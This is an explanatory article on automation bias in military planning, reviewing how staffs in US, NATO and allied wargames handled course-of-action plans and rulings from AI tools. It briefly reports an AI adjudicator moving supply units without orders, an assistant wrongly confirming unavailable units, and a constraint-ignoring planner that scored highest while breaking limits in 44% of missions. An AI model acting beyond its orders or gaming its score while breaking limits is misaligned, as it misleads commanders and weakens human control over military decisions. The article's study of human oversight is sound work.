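# Automation bias in wargaming: why military planners accept courses of action recommended by AI

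## What is automation bias, and where does AI enter military planning?

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants and to use it in place of one's own search and checking. It matters to armies because their planning staffs have begun to work with AI. A staff with one hour to produce a plan can now get one from software in seconds. The staff must then choose whether to spend the rest of the hour testing that plan, refining it or drafting an alternative, because there isn't time to do all three.

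In July 2026 the US Army tried out COA-GPT at Project Convergence, a large experimental exercise at Fort Irwin, California. COA stands for "course of action", a candidate plan for a mission that sets out who does what, where, when and with which means. COA-GPT drafts such plans and helps a staff compare them. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. It is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). It is still a research platform, and its programme manager, Amar Marathe, stresses that it equips soldiers with AI and does not replace them.

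### The planning sequence

US Army staffs plan using the seven-step military decision-making process, which the Center for Army Lessons Learned describes in its *Military Decisionmaking Process* handbook. The staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, tests them against the enemy's likely moves (a step the Army calls "course of action analysis", or wargaming) and compares the results. The commander then approves one course of action, and the staff writes the order. Harrell (2026) estimates in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* that a properly manned planning cell in a division needs about two days to complete the process.

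The fullest account of AI at each step of planning comes from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, which used AI tools in a realistic field exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. Three of its staff officers, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the exercise for the Modern War Institute at West Point. When the division's order arrived, the staff fed it into a tool that extracted the tasks, constraints and deadlines. Within an hour, they had sent their battalions a warning order, which lets subordinate units start preparing early. During mission analysis, a separate tool gave the staff a structured draft to correct. When it was time to write the brigade's order, the plans officer talked through the operation at a map for twenty minutes, and thirty minutes later software had turned the transcript into a first draft. The brigade produced three complete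 orders this way, each in about twenty-three hours.

An Army air assault brigade kept AI out of the middle of the planning sequence, where the staff develops courses of action. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) quotes the brigade's commander, Col. Ryan Bell, as saying that large language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". A better model would fix that technical problem, but it would not answer his staff officers' objection. They believe that deciding where to mass combat power and how much risk to run is what an officer is commissioned to do.

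COA-GPT works in the step that the brigade closed to AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), planners enter the mission information as text and images. A language model, with military doctrine in its prompt, proposes a course of action and revises it when the planners object. Once they approve a version, the system simulates it and scores the result. It adds ten points for eliminating an enemy force or seizing key terrain and subtracts ten for losing a friendly unit or seeing one retreat. It also keeps separate counts of each side's losses. Human staffs usually have time to weigh two or three courses of action, while COA-GPT can generate dozens. No staff will study dozens of plans as closely as it studies three, so staffs are likely to use the scores for the first round of sorting.

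Planners have also used AI in the testing step as the adjudicator, to decide what happens when the two sides' moves meet. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Thad Weist, Skyler Kepley and Braxton Musgrove, an instructor and two students at the Army's Command and General Staff College, describes one such trial. At first the staff gave the model a detailed list of every friendly action, and its rulings kept favouring the friendly side, so people had to step in. The staff found the rulings much more realistic when they came from a second copy of the model, given only the main effort and the key tasks.

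The staff then disbelieved one of the model's rulings. Three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies, and the model put the friendly force at 75% of its strength afterwards and the enemy at 40%. When asked for its reasoning, the model cited the air support and artillery, all of which were fully available. The staff reran the turn with weaker support, and friendly strength came out at 70%, 65% and, with both air support and artillery reduced, 55%. Weist and his co-authors took this as proof that the first ruling was sound, but it shows only that the model's rulings moved in a sensible direction as support weakened. The same model produced all four rulings, and nobody checked any of them against an outside standard, so it remains unclear whether the staff was right to doubt the first one.

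Students at the same college have also used AI to generate the enemy's reactions. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) shows two groups of them meeting in November 2025 to review and validate those reactions.

A staff would normally catch a flawed plan by testing it, but busy staffs skip that step. Harrell reports that in division exercises, Army observers typically see a plan go straight from development to targeting with no course of action analysis. This happens even without AI. Software could make the problem worse by delivering a finished-looking plan sooner, or better by freeing up hours. Bell says that in his brigade, software sped up paperwork and left more time for wargaming.

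### Two meanings of "wargame"

In the planning sequence, the staff uses a wargame to test its own plan. It pits each friendly course of action against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous ones and looks for weaknesses and shortfalls, according to Marine Corps University's *5-3 COA WG Overview*. The university's *5-37 Formal/Informal* describes an informal version that can be as simple as a "what if" conversation between the commander and the staff.

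In its older sense, the word also covers a game designed to train people or to study how they decide. A Prussian chief of staff watched a demonstration in 1824 and wanted the game for his whole army, according to the Australian Army's *Wargaming Handbook*. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires a wargame to have human players who make decisions, friction that makes those decisions hard, and consequences to which the players must respond. If an automated system makes the decisions, NATO calls the activity simulation-assisted analysis. Jux and Morris (2026), in *Wargaming the Complex Battlespace*, call the staff's plan test the most familiar use of wargaming in doctrine, but only one of a wider range of uses. They distinguish professional wargames from improvised plan analysis by their deliberate design.

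When a staff wargames its own plan, the result is supposed to be evidence about the plan, whereas a designed game provides evidence about the players. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), who run designed games at the US Naval War College, defend them in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* as a research method for exploring how people decide under stress and with incomplete information. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) draws on games at the Army War College for evidence about people and AI. No two runs of such games are alike and the samples are small, so they can reveal a pattern of behaviour but can't establish how common it is.

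Compton and colleagues also worry about AI inside the game. They write that players argue with a human adjudicator but often accept a model's ruling without question. They base this on professional experience and give no measurements. The staff college trial is a small counterexample. The officers there challenged the model's ruling, but then let the model settle the argument.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

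Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in work on automated decision aids. They described people using these aids as a shortcut, a "heuristic replacement" for vigilant information seeking. This can lead to two kinds of error, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) defines much as earlier researchers did.

An error of commission is following a machine's wrong advice. The tools used by the brigade at Fort Polk produced wrong unit designations, control measures that were not in the original order, and travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes, all in polished prose. The section chiefs caught these mistakes. They would have made an error of commission if they had sent out an order with a travel time an hour too short and the reserve had arrived an hour late as a result.

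An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no prompt. Suppose the tool that extracts tasks from the division's order misses an instruction to guard a bridge. If nobody rereads the order, the bridge will go unguarded. Errors of omission are harder to catch than errors of commission because the page contains no wrong sentence for a careful officer to notice.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias: a person rejects a machine's advice even though it is good enough to follow. A staff makes this mistake when it discards a correct travel time because last week's was wrong, and sends the column down a slower road. Algorithm aversion can be as deadly as over-trust. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft,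 but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output.

Anchoring means staying close to the first answer seen, even after learning that it is flawed. Suppose the software's plan sends the main attack across a northern bridge, and the engineers then report that the bridge cannot carry tanks. An anchored staff moves the crossing a kilometre upstream without reconsidering whether to attack in the south. This staff checked the plan and found the fault, so the problem differs from accepting a plan unread. A human colleague's first sketch could have had the same effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, accordingly treats anchoring and automation bias as separate effects. Planning tools invite anchoring because their selling point is that the staff starts from a draft.

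Deference is the neutral word for accepting a machine's advice unchecked, since none of these other words fits every case. Deference can be sensible: if a tool has calculated thousands of march times correctly, a staff with an hour to spare should probably spend it on something other than checking the next one.

### Four outcomes of advice

Distinguishing sensible deference from bias requires knowing whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues designed an experiment around this point, with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change the answer. There are four possible outcomes, because the advice can be right or wrong and the person can follow or reject it. The table shows them with invented numbers for two planning staffs that each receive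 100 recommendations from the same tool, 90 of which are right.

| Advice | Response | Outcome | Staff A | Staff B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Followed | Correct use | 88 | 80 |
| Right | Rejected | Algorithm aversion | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong | Followed | Automation bias (error of commission) | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong | Rejected | Correct rejection | 8 | 0 |

A high acceptance rate does not prove bias. Both staffs accept 90 recommendations out of 100, but Staff A follows wrong advice in 2 cases out of 10, while Staff B follows it in all 10. Staff B also refuses more good advice, 10 cases in 90 against Staff A's 2 in 90. It both over-trusts and under-trusts the tool because it cannot tell the tool's good plans from its bad ones. Judging a staff's trust in the tool requires knowing how often it follows the wrong advice it receives and how often it refuses right advice.

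Even in careful studies, the error rate depends on which rounds are counted. In Kahn and colleagues' main count, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds, or 3.9%. But that total includes rounds in which the advice was right, so cadets could not have made the error. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model estimated the cadets' rate at 8.3%.

The count of refusals is less reliable. It records 229 rounds in which cadets rejected correct advice, supposedly after the AI had contradicted their first answer, but the totals are hard to reconcile with that description. The count covers only the easier rounds, of which each of the 236 cadets had five. An AI gave the advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes roughly 519. The published total of 516 therefore seems to include nearly all of these, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, some of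 the "averse" cadets had been right from the start and kept their answer. This is an inference from the published totals, but it is reason enough not to read the 229 as a measure of distrust. The researchers also caution that a cadet may keep an answer out of confidence in it. The experiment could not detect errors of omission either, since cadets could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

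The count leaves out the harder rounds, in which the picture hid one of the aircraft's identifying features, because cadets could not verify the advice in them. Following bad advice is evidence of bias only if the person could have found the fault, and this principle carries over well to planning.

Other features of the aircraft task apply poorly to military planning. A course of action cannot be marked right or wrong the way an identification of an aircraft as friendly or hostile can. The closest substitute is to ask evaluators whether the plan is viable, meaning that it could work with the given forces, time and rules, but evaluators can disagree. The cadets had also committed to an answer before they received any advice. A staff that receives the AI's plan in the first seconds of its planning hour has no earlier answer, so if that plan appears in the final order, an observer cannot tell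 from the order alone whether the staff would have reached it unaided.

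## What have wargames seen teams do with an AI's plan?

Observers of a wargame can hear how a team reaches its decision, which the finished order does not show. The published games involving AI include only one clear case of a player siding with the AI after the team had found a flaw in its plan, at the US Army War College in July 2025. Officers in other games corrected the AI, ignored it or kept it away from the plan altogether. There are no counts from any of the games of how often teams do each of these things.

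### The Army War College games

Two months earlier, in late May 2025, the college's wargamers had tried out the same AI system, Scale AI's generative AI system Donovan, in a week-long classified game for US Army North, the Army's headquarters for North America. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes Donovan's faults, drawing on *Centaur in Training*, William Barry and Blair Wilcox's issue paper on the game. When a planner asked for a movement time, Donovan guessed an answer from its data instead of calculating it. It also handled geography poorly, which made its movement tables even less reliable, and it lost earlier exchanges unless the user managed its memory. These faults remained because the programme that paid for the licences could not pay for improvements.

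Those findings concern the tool, not the officers who used it. In the next game, on 18 July, officers on the college's Theater Army Staff Course played a scenario focused on US Army Pacific. One team had Donovan, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the organisers discouraged the team from using AI at the outset because of what the college had learned from its earlier experiments.

The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the organisers allowed it, early in the game. Donovan's plan looked valid but didn't account for resource limits, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play, the players realised on their own that the plan was flawed, but one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf, who report the exchange, write that the team delayed necessary changes and nearly lost the game because it relied on the machine.

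The players found this flaw with the information they had, so they could have checked for it. The May game had also given reason to expect this kind of flaw, since working out whether forces and supplies will be enough is largely arithmetic. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report whether the players knew about the May findings.

The remark is harder to interpret. Wilcox and Metcalf take it to mean that the machine's approval outweighed what the team had just discovered. The player may have been explaining how the mistake got into the plan, or making an excuse for it. We also don't know how many people were on the team, how long the delay lasted or what the others said. The delay implies that the team eventually changed the plan, so the deference was not unanimous and did not last.

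It is also unclear how much of the delay AI caused, since a colleague's sketch can anchor a team too. Wilcox and Metcalf call the team with Donovan "human-augmented", which suggests that other teams played without it, but they don't compare them. They fairly describe their evidence as "anecdotal and experiential".

In the second case, on 1 July, Army strategists on their basic course worked with Donovan on how the United States should respond to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. But the lead facilitator noticed that the students had left Taiwan out of their proposals. Donovan's output had not mentioned it either, nor had the scenario or the students' papers.

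Wilcox and Metcalf blame the AI for this. They argue that generative AI reasons from what it has already seen and cannot raise a consideration that nothing in its input suggests, so no prompting would have helped. One omission by one model is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion, and they do not describe anyone asking Donovan what the proposal had left out. It is also doubtful that Donovan made the students any worse, or that this was an error of omission. According to the facilitator, student proposals had been leaving Taiwan out ever since it stopped being a popular topic in the news.

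### Corrected or talked round?

Officers at the Army's Command and General Staff College disputed an AI's ruling that left a friendly battalion at 75% strength and the enemy at 40%. They dropped the objection after getting the model's explanation and rerunning the turn. According to the account in Small Wars Journal, they had unknowingly assumed that the supporting aircraft and artillery would make only a marginal difference.

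Two disagreements are mixed up here. The first is about how much support the battalion had, which the scenario specifies. If the scenario gave the battalion full support and the staff assumed it had very little, the staff was wrong and the explanation corrected the mistake.

The second disagreement is about how much difference full support makes, which the model estimated at twenty percentage points of friendly strength. Weist and his co-authors write that the model correctly applied the doctrinal tables in its reference library. An officer could check this by working through the turn by hand with the same tables. They report only one result for each combination of support. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some of the difference between the reruns may be chance. Running the original turn ten times would show how much the figure varies by chance.

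None of this would show whether the explanation persuaded the officers because it was right or because it was fluent. To test that, someone would have to give the model a wrong ruling to defend. A facilitator could swap the two figures, ask the model to justify the result from doctrine, and show the justification to a staff that had not seen the original. If the staff accepts false rulings as readily as true ones, a well-phrased explanation is enough to persuade it. If it accepts the true rulings and rejects the false ones, the explanations are helping it tell them apart. The test would need several rulings of each kind, since a staff can judge one correctly by luck.

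Officers in a larger game at the same college had more to check the AI against. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, a Small Wars Journal article by six instructors and students, describes the game, held on 12 November 2025. Two groups of sixteen officers tested plans they had spent three days developing for a joint task force in the Indo-Pacific. The AI adjudicated, using the scenario, doctrine and tables that gave the probability of a missile destroying its target.

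The officers repeatedly overrode the AI. They raised the enemy's lethality when the AI underestimated how many missiles would arrive at once, corrected its optimistic estimates of losses, and stopped it from moving supply units without orders. In the sixth turn, the AI also identified a coming fuel shortage at a staging base before the supply officers had noticed it. Accepting that warning was presumably sensible.

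The officers checked the AI's rulings quickly. The ruling for each turn typically ran to 800 to 1,200 words, which takes three to five minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and the officers then conferred for 60 to 90 seconds. They may have read it beforehand or divided it up, since a turn lasted 15 to 25 minutes. Still, a minute's discussion leaves time to challenge a figure that looks wrong, but not to recalculate a plausible one. The account lists the mistakes the officers caught, but nobody reviewed the nine turns for mistakes they missed. At least three of the six authors belonged to the groups whose performance they described.

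### Keeping AI away from the plan

The brigade at Fort Polk avoided the War College team's problem by never asking AI for a plan. During course of action development, the commander, plans officer and operations officer built the concepts by hand at the map. The executive officer had AI generate awkward questions, such as what would happen to the fire plan if the main effort broke through thirty minutes early, and took them to a staff meeting.

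The three staff officers who described the exercise for the Modern War Institute say the section chiefs caught the AI's mistakes because they refused to treat its output as validated. The officers credit training and discipline. Their account is good evidence that a staff under pressure can keep checking, but weaker evidence that the checking was complete, because they were writing about their own headquarters and could report only the mistakes that somebody noticed. The exercise also can't show what this staff would have done with a finished plan from an AI, because the staff never received one.

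NATO has tested AI in a wargame but did not report on whether players deferred to it. Its Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran *Frontlines of Rasputitsa* on 28 November 2025 to see how well language models could apply rules, help players, run one side of a conflict and generate scenarios. The Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. In the first, AI played the whole game by itself and produced a coherent story with critical procedural failures. In the second, AI worked with people and was good at teaching the rules but poor at applying them accurately. For the third, the organisers rewrote the rules in a more structured format and repeated the cooperative game, and the AI followed the rules much better.

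A player who checks only whether the AI's story makes sense will miss a broken rule, because the story still makes sense when a rule is broken. The evaluators found the failures because the experiment was designed to find them. Players are focused on winning the game, and the Centre's summary does not report how many of the failures they noticed.

### Do teams resist at first and defer later?

It is plausible that teams resist AI at first and give in once the situation becomes too complex for them to follow, but the support for this is anecdotal at best. No published wargame appears to report this sequence with a study design and numerical results.

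The fullest account of an officer weighing an AI's recommendation is fictional. Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with a story about a duty officer at a corps headquarters, whose AI has been right for a week. It recommends opening fire on a drone swarm over the Baltics. She distrusts the recommendation and tries to reach the unit there, but the enemy is jamming the radio. A second swarm appears, and then another system fills her screen with strike orders it has already drafted. The story ends with thirty seconds left, before she has decided anything.

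Barry and Wilcox had made the same point as a forecast in the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* in May 2025. They expected automation bias to make people accept a machine's solutions, "particularly under the duress of combat operations". The forecast came two months before the July games, so it cannot be based on them. One of the two people who reported those games therefore already expected deference, and an observer with that expectation is more likely to notice and record a remark like "The machine said it was okay".

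The July game does not fit the sequence anyway. That team held back because the organisers had told it to, then turned to Donovan as soon as it could and accepted a plan near the start. Wilcox and Metcalf do not suggest that the situation had become more complex by then.

The closest thing to a real example comes from the staff college's November game. One international officer was sceptical at first about relying on the AI's probabilities instead of dice. Williams and his co-authors write that by the fourth turn the group was using the AI's output to coordinate the fires of several nations. They do not connect this change with rising complexity, and it may have been justified. Officers in the same game also kept correcting the model.

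The Marine Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model in four of its planning exercises in 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), by a teacher and a graduate of the college, compared survey answers with the vendor's usage data. Students used the model most during mission analysis and less in the later steps. In the last and largest exercise, many students who consulted it found its answers redundant, and students generally preferred to ask each other.

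In that final exercise, the bigger staffs let the college assign many students to their own specialities, and students relied on AI mainly outside those. An artillery officer told Chapa and Cantu that he was much keener to use the tool when he had to act as a logistics or information planner. So the pattern may have little to do with complexity. It does suggest that deference is most likely to do damage when officers work outside their field, because they rely on AI more there and are least able to spot a wrong answer. Using AI isn't the same as deferring to it, though, and the college did not measure whether anybody accepted bad advice.

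*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a controlled test, though its players had no military experience. Ten employees of a British defence company were asked to protect a simulated site with a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. In the low-demand version, five threats appeared one after another over ten minutes. The high-demand version had fourteen threats, and several could be active at once. Each person played both versions with and without an AI assistant that suggested the next step.

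| Average per participant | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Short replies to the assistant | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Questions put to the assistant | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Seconds spent looking at the assistant | 109 | 92 |
| Trust in the assistant (score) | 70.0 | 52.5 |
| Threats investigated with the assistant | 96% | 67% |
| Threats investigated without it | 100% | 84% |

Participants consulted the assistant about as much in the high-demand version as before, and trusted it less, which doesn't fit the idea that people lean on AI when they are overloaded. They also investigated about two fewer of the fourteen threats with the assistant than without it, apparently because they looked away from the map to read its text.

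The study had only ten participants, all novices, so it cannot settle the question. The researchers thought the task might have been too simple for the assistant to help much, and they did not measure how often people followed its suggestions. The study also raised demand by quickening the pace and adding tasks, whereas an operational plan can be hard to follow because its parts depend on one another. When a participant asked for more armed units, the assistant confirmed that they were available, although there was only one such unit. Donovan's plan in the War College game also contained a mistake about resources.

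Even a game that recorded early resistance and late deference would not show what caused the change. Situations tend to become more complex as a game goes on, but players also get tired and get used to the tool. A team that has seen ten good answers has some reason to check the eleventh less closely, even in a simple situation. A designer could separate the effects of complexity and familiarity by giving half the teams the most complex situation first. If complexity drives deference, those teams will defer early and check more as the game gets easier, whereas if familiarity drives it, all the teams will defer more towards the end.

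A third possibility is that commanders decide in advance to check less under pressure. The US Army has considered this for AI agents that defend its networks. Breaking Defense reports that executives from fourteen technology companies and members of US Cyber Command worked through an imagined 2027 cyber war in the Army's AI Table Top Exercise 2.0. Brandon Pugh, the Army Secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation, since commanders might accept more risk during a wave of attacks than in peacetime. Under such a policy, people would defer to the AI more as attacks multiplied, and an observer who did not know the policy could easily mistake this for automation bias.

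### What the games have not measured

*Agentic Warfare*, an undated policy brief from Scale AI, the maker of Donovan, says pilot projects have produced "too little comparative evidence". It asks the Pentagon to require every major wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without it. Scale AI would benefit from a larger programme of trials, but it is right that comparative evidence is lacking.

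A few comparisons of AI and human planning exist, but they measure speed or the content of the plans rather than deference to the AI. In the November game at the staff college, the two groups with AI completed nine full turns between them in under three hours, while teams working by hand completed one or two each. At the War College, an international fellow had a team of AI agents plan alongside a human team that used traditional methods. According to a reply posted under the podcast War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (2026), the two produced broadly similar results, though with different emphases and very different amounts of detail. To learn about deference, the college would have to give the AI's plan to a third team and watch what that team did with it.

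The games also lacked planted errors. Kahn and colleagues could count their cadets' mistakes because they knew in advance which aircraft were hostile. In the War College game, nobody knew beforehand that Donovan's plan would exceed the available resources, so there was no fixed starting point for measuring how long the team took to notice. A designer could give every team the same plan with the same hidden flaw, such as a march that needs more fuel than the force has, and tell some teams that the plan came from AI and others that it came from a staff officer. If both groups took equally long to reject the plan, the AI label would not explain the delay.

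Repetition is the hardest thing to supply. If a study observes only one team, and that team stays with a flawed plan, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true share of such teams runs from 2.5% to 100%. Suppose the effect of AI were very large, so that 60% of teams with it would stick with a planted flaw for half an hour, against 30% of teams without it. A researcher would still need about 42 teams of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. With sixteen officers in a team, as at the staff college, that comes to more than 1,300 officers. Smaller teams would reduce the number, as would planting several flaws in each game. But a careless team is likely to miss more than one flaw, so each extra flaw adds less information than an extra team.

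League and Dawson wrote in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that the players, the adjudicators and the structure of a wargame all introduce variables that are very hard to control, and that the full set of experiments would be too large even for a well-funded game. They also mention that games distort behavior by giving players a strong bias towards action. This bias matters for deference because players who are eager to act may accept a ready-made plan that a real headquarters would have waited an hour to approve.

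Another essay in War on the Rocks argues that wargames yield qualitative insights into strategy and decision-making, and that anyone who looks for quantitative rigour in them has misunderstood the method. That is a reasonable defence of the July game. The game shows that an officer on a staff course can cite the AI's approval after the team has found the flaw, but not how often this happens. Studies that compare conditions in larger samples have sometimes found the opposite. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reports this result from two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

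Published games also use models well behind the latest ones. The July team used GPT-4o, and the staff college's trial of the disputed ruling used a model comparable to GPT-4.1. Even the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes about fuel or travel times. It is hard to say whether teams would then be safer, because they would have fewer bad plans to accept but also less practice in catching them.

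Several other games from 2026 used AI in roles that don't test what teams do with its plans. War College seminars used language models to speed up adjudication, according to War Room. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a staff college exercise in which a model played the headquarters above the students' own. The War College planned a strategic game for the new Western Hemisphere Command in spring 2026, partly to set standards for judging such systems, which could eventually help. In October, Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (2026) listed a Marine Corps tournament in which people play against AI. The scores will show which side plays better, but players have no reason to take the AI's advice because it is their opponent.

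## How good are the plans that AI offers?

Accepting an AI's plan unchecked is a mistake only if the staff would have produced a better one by writing its own or by checking the AI's draft. That was true of Donovan's plan in the War College's staff-course game, because the players found its flaw without help. But in September 2025, the best AI tool in a US Air Force experiment produced workable plans about twice as often as the military personnel did. Whether a staff should defer depends a good deal on the type of software and the factors its designers had it consider.

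### How software generates a course of action

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a proposed South Korean system. A language model extracts the tasks, purpose and constraints from the order sent by higher headquarters. Other models turn maps, weather data and sensor reports into a picture of the terrain and the enemy. If nobody has spotted the enemy's artillery, the software estimates its position from enemy doctrine and marks it with a dashed line. The software then generates candidate plans that fit the available routes and forces, simulates each one against the enemy's most likely plan, and ranks them by criteria such as chance of success and expected losses.

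An early mistake carries through every later step. In one example from Park and colleagues, a battalion has to secure a hill and a road. If the software missed the road, the simulation would still run and the ranking would still look sensible, but the top plan would be the best way to secure only the hill. Park and colleagues therefore want mission analysis to be the most precise stage.

Plan generators differ most in how they produce candidate plans. An optimiser searches for the plan with the highest score, whereas a language model writes a plan based on patterns in its training data.

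*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) describes CONCORD, a system that generates and optimises plans for air strikes. It learns by trial and error over 8,000 missions in a wargame simulator. It then produces a complete plan in one step, covering when to suppress the air defences, which routes to fly, which weapons and decoys to use, and when to press the attack. It can also recommend standing down. Every plan must meet fixed limits, such as bringing crewed aircraft home with fuel in reserve and staying out of closed airspace.

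The researchers trained several versions and tested each on 200 new variations of five scenarios. The version that ignored the limits during training earned the highest score, but it broke a limit in 44% of its test missions. Only one version kept its measured rate of violations within 5% in every scenario, by choosing only from plans that a separate risk model had predicted to be safe. This matters when a staff picks the top plan from a ranked list. If the score leaves something out, the search will tend to favour plans that do badly on it, because ignoring it doesn't lower the score and often improves the results that the score does measure.

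An overall success rate can also mislead. Bagci and colleagues imagine a cautious plan that never breaks a limit in situation A but breaks one 10% of the time in situation B. If the two situations are equally common, the average is 5%, which seems acceptable, but a staff in situation B faces twice that risk. One of their trained versions could similarly meet its average target and still break limits almost four times too often in a single scenario.

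A tester needs at least 59 trials without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a plan breaks a limit no more than 5% of the time. A staff that has watched a tool produce ten sound plans has much weaker evidence, because a tool that fails one time in five would still produce ten sound plans in a row about 11% of the time.

Bagci and colleagues point out that language models such as the one in COA-GPT have no tested failure rate of this kind. But a commander can tell a language model in plain English that the bridge must stay intact, while an optimiser can account for this only if someone has turned it into a variable. *IFPV* (2026) proposes combining the two approaches. Language models interpret the commander's intent and draft the plans, other software checks the hard limits, and a simulated opponent then tests the remaining plans.

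### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared AI tools with people in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each one, software teams from the Air Force and several companies spend up to two weeks building tools for one part of battle management. Military battle managers then try the tools in simulated combat.

| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
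|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Decisions seven times faster with AI | AI errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match a weapon system to a target | AI: ten plans in about 8 seconds. People: three in 16 minutes | AI accuracy on par with people's, but not all plans workable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build a complete course of action | AI: under a minute. People: about 19 minutes | Best AI tool: 97% viable. People: 48% |

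*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force press release, reports that US and Canadian battle managers in DASH-1 worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. The software produced three times as many valid solutions. Because the run without AI always came first, some of the improvement may have come from practice. The press release gives no error rates to support its use of the phrase "on par".

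DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports firsthand that the DASH-2 tools took in each new tasking and returned a ranked list of weapon systems, often with reasons. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who took part, was cautious about the solutions' quality. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) adds that such subtle errors take more expertise to correct than blatant ones.

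Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the official press release, sounds more positive and reports that the AI was as accurate as people. Claude and the press release could both be right if the people's plans were often faulty too.

The same release mentions a tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time and would have been valid more than 90% of the time after a single change to the algorithm, so one fault caused at least two-thirds of the invalid recommendations. Ten plans from such a tool may all share the same error. If the software ignores cloud, it can choose the wrong weapon in all ten, and comparing them with one another won't reveal the problem. But an officer who spots the fault in one plan knows what to look for in the rest.

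### How far to trust the 97%

The AI outperformed people most clearly in the DASH-3 experiment. Personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike and protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best AI tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people wrote. If those rates held in a real headquarters, staff would do better to accept the best tool's plan unread than to write their own.

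An experienced staff working on a familiar problem would probably score above the 48% that human planners scored in the experiment. Col. John Ohlund, who directed it, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and given them an hour under pressure. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages of briefing to absorb beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered it.

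The 97% figure is for the best tool only. Neither account gives an average for the other tools or specifies whether the best one was an optimiser, a language model or a mixture. Its developers had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form their software could process. A staff in the field would have to do that work itself or give the tool messier data. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

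Weather is another reason for caution. The simulation could not fully represent it, so people announced effects such as airfield closures and delays instead. The tools may therefore have had little chance in DASH-3 to repeat the mistake with cloud that Claude described in DASH-2.

The Air Force also did the judging, and neither account says how the evaluators decided or whether they knew which plans came from AI. Qualified planners often disagree when they judge plans. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four of them marked AI-written planning briefs against the same pass/fail requirements, and their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That much disagreement could not plausibly explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but a lenient panel might turn 85% into 97%.

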